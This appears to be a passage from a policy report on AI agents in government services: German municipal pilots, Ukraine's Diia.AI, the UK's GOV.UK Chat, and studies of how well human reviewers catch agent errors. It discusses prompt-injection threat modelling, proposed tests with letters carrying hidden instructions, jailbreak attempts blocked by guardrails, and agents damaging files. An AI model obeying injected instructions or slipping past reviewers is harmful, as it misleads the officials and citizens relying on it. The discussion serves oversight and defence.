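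BMDS wants municipal IT providers to help open up interfaces, and proposes a shared software layer between language models and specialist systems. This layer could check permissions and record actions in one place for many products. It would need strong protection, because a breach could expose several kinds of case at once.

### Did the workarounds hide part of the gain?

BMDS argues that "workaround bias" probably makes the measured savings too low, because manual workarounds took time that a fully integrated product would not need. This is plausible when a clerk exports files as part of the measured work, but the direction of the bias depends on who did the exporting and whether anyone counted the time.

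If 20 of the 180 minutes per application in Myo's figures went on exporting and copying, an interface would cut the work to 160 minutes and raise the saving from 31 to 38 per cent. If instead a colleague in the IT department spent another 20 minutes on these tasks and the evaluation left them out, the real total would be 200 minutes and the saving only 23 per cent.

The argument does not apply to the summ ai pilots, which needed no interface. It also does not address Deepset's accuracy, because a faster connection would not correct a wrong asset figure. It explains little of a turnaround measured in days, unless files sat in an exchange folder for a long time.

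Other factors push the results in the opposite direction. Pilot staff had volunteered, the start-ups were on hand to help, and many of the pairs already knew each other. BMDS also reports that integrated products needed four to 12 weeks of coordination and adaptation, whereas every process-modelling pilot started within four weeks. A clerk who copies figures by hand may notice an absurd one, so an integrated system might need a separate check, which would use up some of the time saved.

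BMDS could measure the true gain with little extra effort in another round by timing the export, the agent's work, the check and the corrections separately. Without those timings, the true gain could be higher or lower than reported.

### Repeated data-protection reviews

Germany has 16 state data-protection laws alongside the EU regulation, and officials interpret the rules differently. In the Myo pilots, some municipalities approved an external cloud storage service, while others could not use it for the same purpose and had to send PDFs and letters instead. In Bielefeld, reviews delayed the start of Speechmind.

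The municipalities handled the data in four ways. Some processed sensitive data on certified European cloud services, with an external impact assessment and strict contracts. Others used synthetic data, chose systems that do not store sensitive data permanently, or used only products that mainly process data about employees. All the start-ups guaranteed by contract that they would not use municipal data to train models. This addresses an important concern, but an agent could still put data in the wrong letter.

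BMDS wants municipalities to accept each other's reviews, under the motto "one checks for all". It also plans to build an AI assistant, with which it aims to cut the preliminary review from 3–5 days to 15–30 minutes.

It makes sense for the twenty towns to share facts about the product, such as where the supplier stores data or which subcontractors it uses, instead of each asking the same questions. Each office still has to decide which files the agent may open, who may see the results and when to delete them. BMDS accepts that local reviews will remain necessary. A quick approval from an AI assistant could make these reviews careless, particularly if a busy official treats it as the review itself.

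### Hosting and security

Of the nine start-ups, BMDS rates four as independent of particular cloud providers, three as able to move with some work and two as highly dependent. It wants products that run in containers and can move to the Deutschland-Stack, a planned shared government infrastructure. Some start-ups would have to rewrite parts of their software first.

Running strong open models on government machines also requires expensive processors with terabytes of memory. Deepset's cost came to about a dollar per application because a cloud service charges for each one, whereas an authority with its own hardware pays even when the machines are idle. A small town could hardly justify that expense alone, so independence from suppliers probably requires shared computing centres.

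The cloud providers generally held recognised security certificates, and some start-ups added their own protections. One product processed audio only in temporary memory. Another encrypted each customer's data with separate keys and destroyed the keys at the end of the contract, which leaves any remaining copies unreadable. These measures help protect against stolen disks and forgotten backups, but they don't help when an agent with valid access follows a malicious instruction.

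BMDS considered such threats in workshops, using an adapted version of STRIDE, a method that looks for six kinds of threat, including false identities, tampering, leaks and excessive rights. The teams imagined different attackers and diagrammed the steps each might take. Their main concerns were prompt injection, discrimination learned from historical data, leaks, and attacks through outside software libraries. BMDS lists input filters, least privilege and continuous monitoring as countermeasures.

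BMDS calls the overall result of the workshops positive because the start-ups already understood the risks well. But the report contains no results from an attempted attack, so it doesn't show whether the agents would resist one. In Singapore, by contrast, the testers planted hostile text and watched what the agent did. Resistance to attack matters most for Lector.ai, which reads post from anyone, works with sensitive files and, in BMDS's classification, can write through its tools. Under Meta's Rule of Two, that combination calls for supervision. The Hub could have tested a copy of the system with fifty letters containing hidden instructions and counted how many changed the outcome.

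### Approval at launch and supervision afterwards

The Hub's reviews took place mainly before a product went into use. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) had reported the same pattern from interviews with six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal).

The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consult these units at specific points, such as when they launch a project, use a new type of data or add a feature. After approval, oversight generally stops until the next consultation. Some interviewees reported reducing a project's scope before showing it to the reviewers, because the relationship was often adversarial.

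Reviewing software only when an office changes the product, the data or the purpose works tolerably if the software does the same thing every day. But an agent can start to fail without any such change. Suppose an office approves a mail-sorting agent in March and a pension insurer redesigns its letters in May. The agent starts sending the letters to the wrong department, but nobody calls the data-protection officer because the office has made none of the changes that trigger a review.

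Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents need continuous supervision. A separate unit cannot provide all of it, because an agent produces too many events to refer each one to that unit. They therefore want to move much of the responsibility to the departments that use the agent, whose staff know what a correct case looks like. They would keep some central oversight, partly because a tool can influence the judgement of the staff who supervise it.

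Finding time for supervision is difficult. The interviewees described heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. In the Hub, five of the nine start-ups named lack of staff time as the main obstacle. An office that wants continuous supervision may have to use some of the time the agent saves. For example, Myo reportedly saves 80 minutes per application, and a manager could reserve ten of those for checking the original documents.

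The study is small, and all the participants came from a course on AI in government that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. Only one was a municipal official, who cannot represent thousands of town halls. But the Hub's experience fits the study well. Shared reviews and a faster assistant would improve the approval at launch, but they would not settle who monitors the agent afterward.

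Schmitz and colleagues also advise developers to design supervision screens with the officials who will use them, and not to assume that software can observe the whole process. A caseworker needs to see when the rent on the form differs from the rent in the contract. A chart of tool calls and response times is useful to an engineer but won't help the caseworker decide a claim.

BMDS recognises automation bias and recommends training against it. In the same report, it lists automation bias among the criticisms that its communication strategy had transparently refuted, and names the news site netzpolitik.org as a source of such concerns. A figure for how often caseworkers corrected the software would have been a better reply, but BMDS gives none.

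### Questions in parliament and a second round

When the Greens asked how the government would choose pilots for regular operation, it replied in May with several criteria, including technical fit with the municipality's systems, correct results within the law and practical feasibility, according to the Bundestag record. The results report has a great deal on technical fit but little on correct results. Only Deepset's pilot has accuracy figures for casework, though Tucan.ai's has a score for its summaries. BMDS's strict conditions for a nationwide rollout include open interfaces, reuse in other municipalities and no dependence on a single supplier, but not a maximum error rate.

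Another opposition party, the AfD, took up the issue in the summer. Jünger and Rupp (2026) asked in *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* how the government would keep human reviewers from merely confirming what the AI had in effect already decided. They also asked for target error rates and for the rules that apply to staff who check, change or reject an agent's output.

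The government addressed a similar question on 27 August, in reply to a separate AfD inquiry about AI in federal decisions. In the Bundestag's *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), it referred to the EU's rules on human oversight, which vary by system. It also stated that users must check all results and that people bear final responsibility, so the usual scenarios for errors and liability still apply. The reply establishes who is answerable for a wrong decision, but does not specify how much time that person gets to check the results or which documents they must open.

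BMDS planned a second round with more start-ups. DigitalService's *Zweite Pilotierung*, a questionnaire for interested municipalities, gave the pilot period as 7 September to 11 December 2026. It asked whether they had established procedures for data-protection approval, whether their IT departments could build interfaces themselves and whether they had enough staff to take part in the evaluation. The answers should help the organisers identify municipalities where waiting for approval or an interface could take up the whole pilot.

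The planned pilot period was only about two weeks longer than the first, although BMDS had concluded that complex specialist systems need longer pilots. If an office took 85 days to process a care application, the former average, it would finish within the planned period only if the application arrived in the first ten days.

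## National assistants for citizens: Ukraine's Diia.AI and the United Kingdom's GOV.UK

In the German pilots, a caseworker checked the software's work before anyone decided a case. Ukraine and the United Kingdom have built assistants for the public to use directly, so the person who checks the result is usually the person it affects. Ukraine's assistant issues a few simple official documents. The UK's assistant answers questions about government guidance and takes no action. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, said Ukraine's assistant inspired its plans to offer simple transactions by chat.

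### An income certificate from Diia.AI

Diia is Ukraine's official app and web portal for public services. It has over 24 million app users and more than 7 million portal users, according to *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, an article by Koval, the deputy minister of digital transformation. In September 2025 the ministry added an assistant called Diia.AI to the portal. It gives guidance on more than 150 services, and the first one it could complete in the chat was issuing an income certificate, an official record of a person's earnings.

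Someone who needs an income certificate, for example to apply for help with rent, can type "Give me an income certificate" and Diia.AI orders it without sending them to a menu or a form. They presumably have to sign in first, since the certificate arrives in their personal account. It also arrives by email, and delivery is instant according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026).

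Neither RBC-Ukraine nor the ministry describes the login or says whether the user has to confirm the order before it goes through. If the assistant only asks "Shall I order the certificate?", she will say yes, because she has just requested it. A useful confirmation would show her the type of certificate and the period it covers, since the assistant could have misunderstood either one.

The certificate was a sensible first service because ordering one should not change her tax record, and the information goes only to the person it describes. If she notices that it covers the wrong year, she can order another. Otherwise, the rent office may reject her claim a month later, perhaps after the deadline, and she may never learn that the assistant misread her request.

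The risk of error also depends on which part of the system fills in the figures. Ordinary software can copy them from a register into a template the same way each time. A language model typing them could get one wrong, and the certificate would look just as official. The ministry's account of its data protection suggests that ordinary software fills them in, but does not confirm it.

### The gateway between user and model

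Diia.AI uses Gemini Flash, a Google model that runs on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for businesses. In *A global case study from Google* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation describes a gateway between the user and the model. The ministry says the model has no access to raw personal data and bases every response on anonymised information.

The ministry does not set out the steps, but a gateway of this kind could work as follows. The woman includes her name and tax number in her message. The gateway replaces both with placeholders before passing the message to the model, so the model can interpret the request without receiving her identity. The model returns only the name of a service and a year. Diia's own software, which identifies her from her sign-in, then fetches her record and issues the certificate. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw similarly uses placeholders to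 keep passwords from an agent.

This design would also limit what a dishonest user could do. If someone got the model to request a neighbour's certificate, the software would still look up only the signed-in user. That protection depends on the software ignoring any name the model supplies, so testers should check it separately from the anonymisation.

Free text is harder to anonymise than a tax number, which has a fixed format that a program can find. A sentence such as "I lost my job at the village bakery after my son's operation" contains no number but could still identify the writer to anyone from the village. The ministry has not explained how the gateway handles such sentences or how often it misses personal details.

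The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has also given two different accounts of how the system handles personal data. In March 2026 it said that the model does not get raw personal data. In May, *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) made the narrower claim that personal data does not enter the public Gemini model and stays within Diia's secured perimeter. The May claim would still be true if a private copy of Gemini inside that perimeter received all of that data. An outside auditor could check whether the model gets raw personal data by inspecting its inputs.

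Neither arrangement would make the answers more accurate. If the model has no access to the woman's record, its answer can't include a warning that the certificate she asked for will be blank because she had no income that year.

### Services added in 2026

On 14 May 2026 the ministry added Diia.AI to the mobile app with three services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. It called the release an open beta and encouraged people to try different requests because, it said, the agent was still learning. Users were testing it on their own documents and fines, so the beta was much closer to a live service than to a sandbox.

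An adult can easily check her own address on a certificate, but a parent of two children also has to check that the assistant chose the right child. This is easy to overlook if both children live at the same address, and the parent might discover the mistake only when a school rejects the document.

The assistant notifies drivers of traffic fines in the chat without being asked, and includes a payment link. Drivers make the payment themselves, which is a stronger safeguard than a "yes" in a conversation. But a driver who sees a fine and a payment link in the same message may pay a penalty they could have contested, and the ministry's announcement does not mention a link for disputing fines. Getting money back is also likely to take longer than replacing a certificate.

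The ministry has since added a voice mode to the portal. *Голосовой помощник в Дія.AI* ("Voice assistant in Diia.AI") reports that the designers intended it for older people and people with impaired vision, and that users must enable it in their profile settings. The assistant reads its answer aloud while displaying the text. A user who can't read the screen must rely on the audio, so the assistant should read out the name and dates on a certificate before she orders it.

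According to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026), the ministry next plans to have Diia offer people programmes and payments they qualify for without waiting for a request, using facts already in state registers, such as whether someone is a student. It wants to launch the first such service by the end of 2026. Users can decline unwanted offers but can't tell when one is missing. If a register wrongly lists a student as having left university, she will get no suggestion and may conclude that she doesn't qualify. Only the state can find such errors, by comparing the people entitled to a payment with the people who got the offer.

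### Users and completed services

The published figures mostly count people who tried the assistant. The latest come from EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), which relies on the ministry's numbers.

| Period | People who used the assistant | Services completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, first two weeks | 20,000, who sent 64,000 messages | Not given | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
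| Portal, by March 2026 | Over 200,000 | Over 6,000 certificates | RBC-Ukraine |
| App, first 24 hours (May 2026) | 100,000 | Not given | Koval |
| App, first week | Over 1 million | Not given | Koval |
| App, first month | 3 million | No separate count | EconoTimes |
| Portal, by June 2026 | Over 350,000, who sent 2 million messages | Not given | EconoTimes |

By March, there were about three completed certificates for every hundred people who had used the portal assistant. Many people only wanted information about one of the 150 services, so this ratio doesn't show how often the assistant failed. To measure that, the ministry would have to count the people who asked for a certificate and didn't get the right one.

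EconoTimes reports that 3 million people used the agent to generate records and pay fines, but the figure could count either completed services or people who opened the chat. Given the ratio on the portal, the second seems more likely.

In May, razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) pointed out that the ministry publishes statistics on reach and speed, but no error rate and no way to appeal against the agent's actions. The ministry's March and May announcements also don't include an error rate or a way to appeal.

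People do some checking in Diia's support service, where a separate AI consultant handles over 90 per cent of enquiries and human staff take the complex ones. Former support operators now train the models and check their responses, according to razomua.media, but the outlet gives no figures for how many responses they check or how many are wrong. The 90 per cent may also include enquiries that were closed without being solved.

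An appeal route for a certificate could be as simple as a button that sends the document to an official authorised to correct it. The user shouldn't first have to work out whether the assistant misunderstood her or the register was out of date, since both errors can look the same to her, such as a wrong address on the certificate.

### GOV.UK Chat answers questions and does not act

GOV.UK Chat searches the guidance on the government's website for passages that match a question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages it used. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) dated October 2025, states that the tool makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. It is a chatbot rather than an agent under the definition used here, although its model chooses among several set ways to respond. A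 wrong answer can cost someone money only if they act on it.

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots, which its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent across all topics.

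Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Answers marked inaccurate often covered only part of the question. The score is strict in that sense, but an incomplete answer can still cause harm, for instance if it tells a parent how to claim childcare support but leaves out the deadline.

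GOV.UK Chat declines questions that government guidance doesn't cover. In the web pilot, it also failed to answer some in-scope questions because people had phrased them unclearly. GDS therefore had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88 per cent of in-scope questions. If the accuracy score counts only the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 12 get no answer, and 9 get an answer with an error or a gap. GOV.UK Chat links to the original guidance because people who get a flawed answer, unlike those who get none, may not know that they need to look elsewhere.

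The satisfaction figures are much less certain. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 per cent found the tool useful and 64 per cent were satisfied with it, but the app study analysed only 45 survey responses. If the percentages are based on those responses, as the arithmetic suggests (33 and 29 people out of 45), each has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points.

GDS made the tool available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the tool performed at the same level as in the recent pilot. At the pilot's rates, up to about 1,300 of the answers would be flawed. The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so the number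 of errors could grow quickly as more people try the tool.

### The user as the human reviewer

DSIT's entry for "human review" in its official record names the user, who can see which pages informed an answer and is encouraged to check them. Under "appeals and review", DSIT writes that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions. This is formally true, but participants told GDS that the answers helped them decide what to do next, and some said the tool had saved them a call to a department.

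The app's three introductory screens explain what the tool is for, the need to check its answers, and how the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses people's conversations. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found the tool more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. People who are impressed by a tool may check it less. GDS hasn't published the share of users who open the linked pages, but it could probably calculate this from the 4,764 user journeys it analysed in the web pilot.

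The Government Digital Service (GDS) does some of the checking itself. Its automated monitoring flags possible problems in live conversations for staff to review, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS also runs one automatic check, called a guardrail, on the question and another on the answer. Its *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that each is a further call to a language model. The first looks for attempts to manipulate the tool, and the second for content such as personal data, illegal advice or political rhetoric.

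The second check conflicts with users' wish for speed. Answers take 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster ones. GDS plans to show each answer as the model writes it, so users could read the first sentence before the software has checked the last. The guardrails therefore need a redesign. This problem is manageable for a chatbot, which can withdraw a bad sentence, but an agent couldn't take back a form it had already submitted.

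### Attempts to make the chatbot break its rules

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to trick an AI system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts in the two pilots and reports that the guardrails stopped them all. Even if those attempts were typical and independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The count may also miss successful attempts that nobody recognised.

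Before the web pilot, the Government Digital Service acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that its own testers had jailbroken the tool and that others might too. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, later assessed it. DSIT's record describes the tool as resilient overall but adds that nobody can guarantee that every jailbreak attempt will fail.

The stakes are fairly low while GOV.UK Chat only answers questions. Someone who tricks it into writing a rude poem about a minister embarrasses the government but does not harm anyone's claim. GOV.UK Chat also reads only material the government has published, so outsiders have few places to hide instructions for it. An assistant that read job adverts would lose this protection, because anyone can post an advert.

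The tool rejects questions that contain personal data in a common format, such as a phone number, email address or card number. A diagnosis or a home address has no such format, so it may reach the model, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) stores questions and answers for 12 months. Several people who commented on GDS's December 2025 blog post asked for help with their own cases and included personal information, which staff had to edit out.

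### The assistant for jobseekers

In August 2025, the UK government invited AI companies to help build a prototype agent within six to twelve months (*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*). Each new stage would begin only after an evaluation, and if every stage succeeded, a national service could follow from the end of 2027. The government imagined an agent that would fill in forms and book appointments, and could help someone who moved home update their driving licence and register with a doctor.

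In January 2026, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot the assistant, starting with employment. Anthropic describes an agentic system that would give personalised career advice, help people find training, explain available support and direct them to the right service. The company's engineers would work alongside GDS staff so that the government could eventually maintain the assistant alone. The UK government expected the pilot to begin later in 2026 and promised that using the assistant would be optional.

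The new assistant's main purpose is to give advice, whereas GOV.UK Chat is designed not to and has guardrails to filter out any advice it produces. Advice is also harder to assess. Assessors can compare an answer about childcare with the official page, but there is no official page on whether a particular 19-year-old should become an electrician. GDS would need other measures, such as whether people started the training the assistant recommended and were still on it six months later.

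The assistant would also remember earlier conversations, so that people don't have to start again each time. Anthropic promises users full control over their data, including what the assistant remembers, and the right to opt out at any time. To have that control, users need to be able to read the stored notes. A note such as "not interested in night shifts" might reflect one bad week but shape recommendations for months. The announcement does not cover whether deleting a note also removes it from the system's logs, or whether staff who handle a user's benefits can see it.

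Little has been published about progress. A team called AI Studio tested a careers prototype with people aged 16 to 24. Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* reports "very positive" first signals from this work, but gives no numbers and quotes only one participant's enthusiastic comment. In late November 2026, the Government Digital Service's roadmap said that a first pilot with the same age group, on choosing a career and applying for jobs or training, had already taken place. It gave no number of participants, accuracy score or outcome. This may be the pilot announced in January, since the subject and timing fit, but the roadmap does not name Anthropic.

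GDS's next dated goal is for GOV.UK Chat to use an agent loop by March 2027 to produce better and faster answers, on a technical base that allows more functions later. So the agent will at first act only within its search for information.

Two other projects are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026, SME Web reported a three-month trial of a "job centre in your pocket", an AI tool to help people find jobs and write CVs. In January 2027, government engineers will start building tools for young jobseekers and career advisers in Liverpool. In that project, trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026).

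### What a user can and cannot supervise

In May 2026, Oleksandr Borniakov, then Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, described a future in which government services become "invisible" while the agent does the complex work. AI Studio instead aims to make the agent's work visible. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs describes sessions at Citizens Advice, a British charity, where advisers printed out plans and laid them on the table so that clients could point to parts of them and question them. He suggests that an agent should present its work as separate tasks. Before giving permission, the user could open each task to read what it requires, its consequences and why the agent proposed it.

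Borniakov is mostly right about income certificates, because the request takes one step and a list of tasks would only slow the user down. Seeing the steps matters more when one request leads to several actions. Kowalczyk, in *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, describes a test environment where an agent bundles services, such as updating someone's address across government after a move. If the agent has the wrong flat number and the user approves the bundle, the error goes to every department on the list. The user would need to see the full address before approving it, and to have one place to correct it afterwards.

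AI Studio's interviews with carers, teachers and charity workers also suggest separating planning from action. Downs argues in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* that people should be able to explore, pause or abandon a plan before they commit to anything. Confirming every sentence would be tiresome, but a clear boundary between "thinking about moving" and "tell the tax office I have moved" would add little burden. These are still design ideas, and neither article reports a test of whether they help users catch more mistakes.

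As with Singapore's assistance forms, users know their own circumstances but may not understand the rules. They have a strong reason to care about the result, and each has only one case to check, compared with an official's forty. They can catch errors in their own details, such as the wrong rent, but won't notice if the agent overlooks a benefit they have never heard of.

A user sees only her own case. If an update makes Diia.AI choose the wrong year for one certificate in a hundred, each affected user sees a single odd mistake and probably blames herself. Somebody at the ministry has to look across thousands of requests to notice the pattern. The authority therefore shouldn't treat a user's approval as proof that the result was right, and it still has to review results afterwards.

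The person using the phone is also sometimes acting for someone else. Downs found that parents help their children with government business and carers act for others, and he wants agents to support this. A son who orders certificates for his elderly father may approve an old address that the father would have corrected. The service would need to record that two people are involved and send the father a copy he can read.

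## Human review under load: US agencies and studies of approvers

On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that the department could no longer keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. Rojas called the practice "untenable" because cutbacks had left too few staff and too little contract support. Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

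Rojas would still restrict the agents to minimal privileges and a minimal role. They would run without a person only where the agency had a good risk-management framework, an analysis of its networks and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between internal systems and the internet. Zero-trust rules, which require every user and program to be authorised for each resource, would support continuous monitoring. Rojas acknowledged that the department was still working out this approach and that suppliers would have to improve their tools.

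These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they would miss most ordinary mistakes. If an agent enters the wrong income, a network monitor would register a permitted update. A wrong benefit amount looks like any other amount, unlike faults in Rojas's field, IT security, which often show up as a broken service or a strange connection.

Other officials at the conference were less willing to abandon human review. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection favoured it, and compared AI to a gun given to a child, where the adult who supplied it remains responsible. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. Staff at the Library of Congress often propose more AI experiments than the support team can handle, so governance also needs people.

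Staffing is also a concern in other departments. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that Veterans Affairs employees had told a member of Congress that claims technology was producing incorrect information. Bracken (2026), in *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*, reported that a Treasury unit was recruiting IT staff again in November after broad cuts, while expanding its use of AI.

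### A review procedure from food assistance

US agencies have published little about how staff review an agent's work on real cases. In June, the Department of Health and Human Services was still planning a pilot for employees who need more than chatbots, to learn how they use more advanced tools (Kelley (2026), in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*). The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) has a better-documented review procedure, although it checks the work of people rather than AI agents.

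State agencies decide who gets SNAP and how much. Each month they draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The USDA uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is based on the sum of overpayments and underpayments. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the benefits, which could cost some states over a billion dollars a year.

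Some states therefore have an experienced reviewer check a case after the caseworker's preliminary decision and before payment. The reviewer returns the case if something is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes one state where reviewers spent under five minutes on each case when they checked only income, and about seven and a half minutes when they checked more broadly. The state projected that checking cases chosen by three simple rules would cut its error rate by about a quarter.

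### What review time buys

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to prepare 1,000 cases a day, and the agent gets 4 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers spend six minutes on each case and catch 70 per cent of the 40 errors, so 12 get through. If the office then halves the review time per case and reviewers catch only 40 per cent, 24 errors get through.

The cut saves 50 hours of review a day, the work of about seven full-time reviewers if each reviews for seven hours. It also lets 12 more errors through, so the office saves roughly four hours for each extra error. If a wrong decision takes more than four hours to put right, counting the complaint, the new calculation and the back payment, the cut saves no staff time. This doesn't include the applicant's own time or missed rent.

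Approving every action is worse. If an agent takes 30 actions per case and a person needs 20 seconds to read and approve each one, approval takes 10 minutes per case.

| Arrangement in the invented office | Approvals a day | Staff time a day | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute review of each case | 1,000 | 100 hours | 12 |
| Three-minute review of each case | 1,000 | 50 hours | 24 |
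| Approval of every action | 30,000 | 167 hours | Depends on whether people still read |

The office would need about 24 people approving actions all day. If each wrong case contains one wrong action, each reviewer would see one in every 750 approvals, or about one every four hours. Few people would still be reading closely by then. A manager could cut the time per approval from 20 seconds to five, which would reduce the work to 42 hours, but reviewers would probably then click to approve without reading.

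Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1 per cent of the 960 cases the agent got right, they add about ten mistakes a day, nearly as many as they miss in the six-minute review.

### How people approve in practice

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it is better evidence for this mechanism than for any particular error rate.

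The best usage data come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, it used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users shift towards live monitoring. Newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, but by their 750th session, users did so over 40 per cent of the time. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.

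Users also interrupted agents for reasons other than spotting a mistake. In 17 per cent of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent users already had enough help to carry on alone.

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer in the invented office would approve 96 per cent of cases. It is more telling that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

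*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a short command but not the files it would change. Some reports involved both problems.

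### How many errors people catch

Anthropic also ran a controlled test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

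The result is hard to dismiss because the sample is large and the dangerous commands were obvious. But the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached fifty prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

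*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a smaller independent experiment, looked at errors that are harder to see. Its 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and in the other two passed the check but broke one of the written requirements (a silent defect). The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

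Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 79 per cent of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference may reflect more careful checking, but the longer time also includes fixing the code. Giving everyone twice as long would not necessarily double the number of defects they catch.

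A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. The catch rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise.

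In the experiment, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people caught, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners caught 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. This gives little support to the objection, which Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will get used to agents as they did to search engines. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that an office should protect its staff's knowledge of benefit rules before it spends money on AI courses.

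### From programmers to caseworkers

A programmer who approves a command can run a test and see at once whether the code works, but a caseworker who approves a claim has the payslip and the rules, often has no test, and may learn of a mistake months later from an appeal. Caseworkers also see many similar cases, which helps them notice an odd one but makes the work more monotonous. They have a professional duty to the applicant that a paid tester in a practice environment lacks.

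In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answers, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent.

Caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group. But caseworkers also showed automation bias, despite knowing the field. Wrong suggestions made them less accurate even on questions they could usually answer, and cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest ones.

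Caseworkers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right rejected so many of its answers that they scored only 65 per cent, which was worse than if they had followed it every time. No office can know in advance that its chatbot is always right, but the finding shows that human review can introduce errors even when the reviewers are conscientious.

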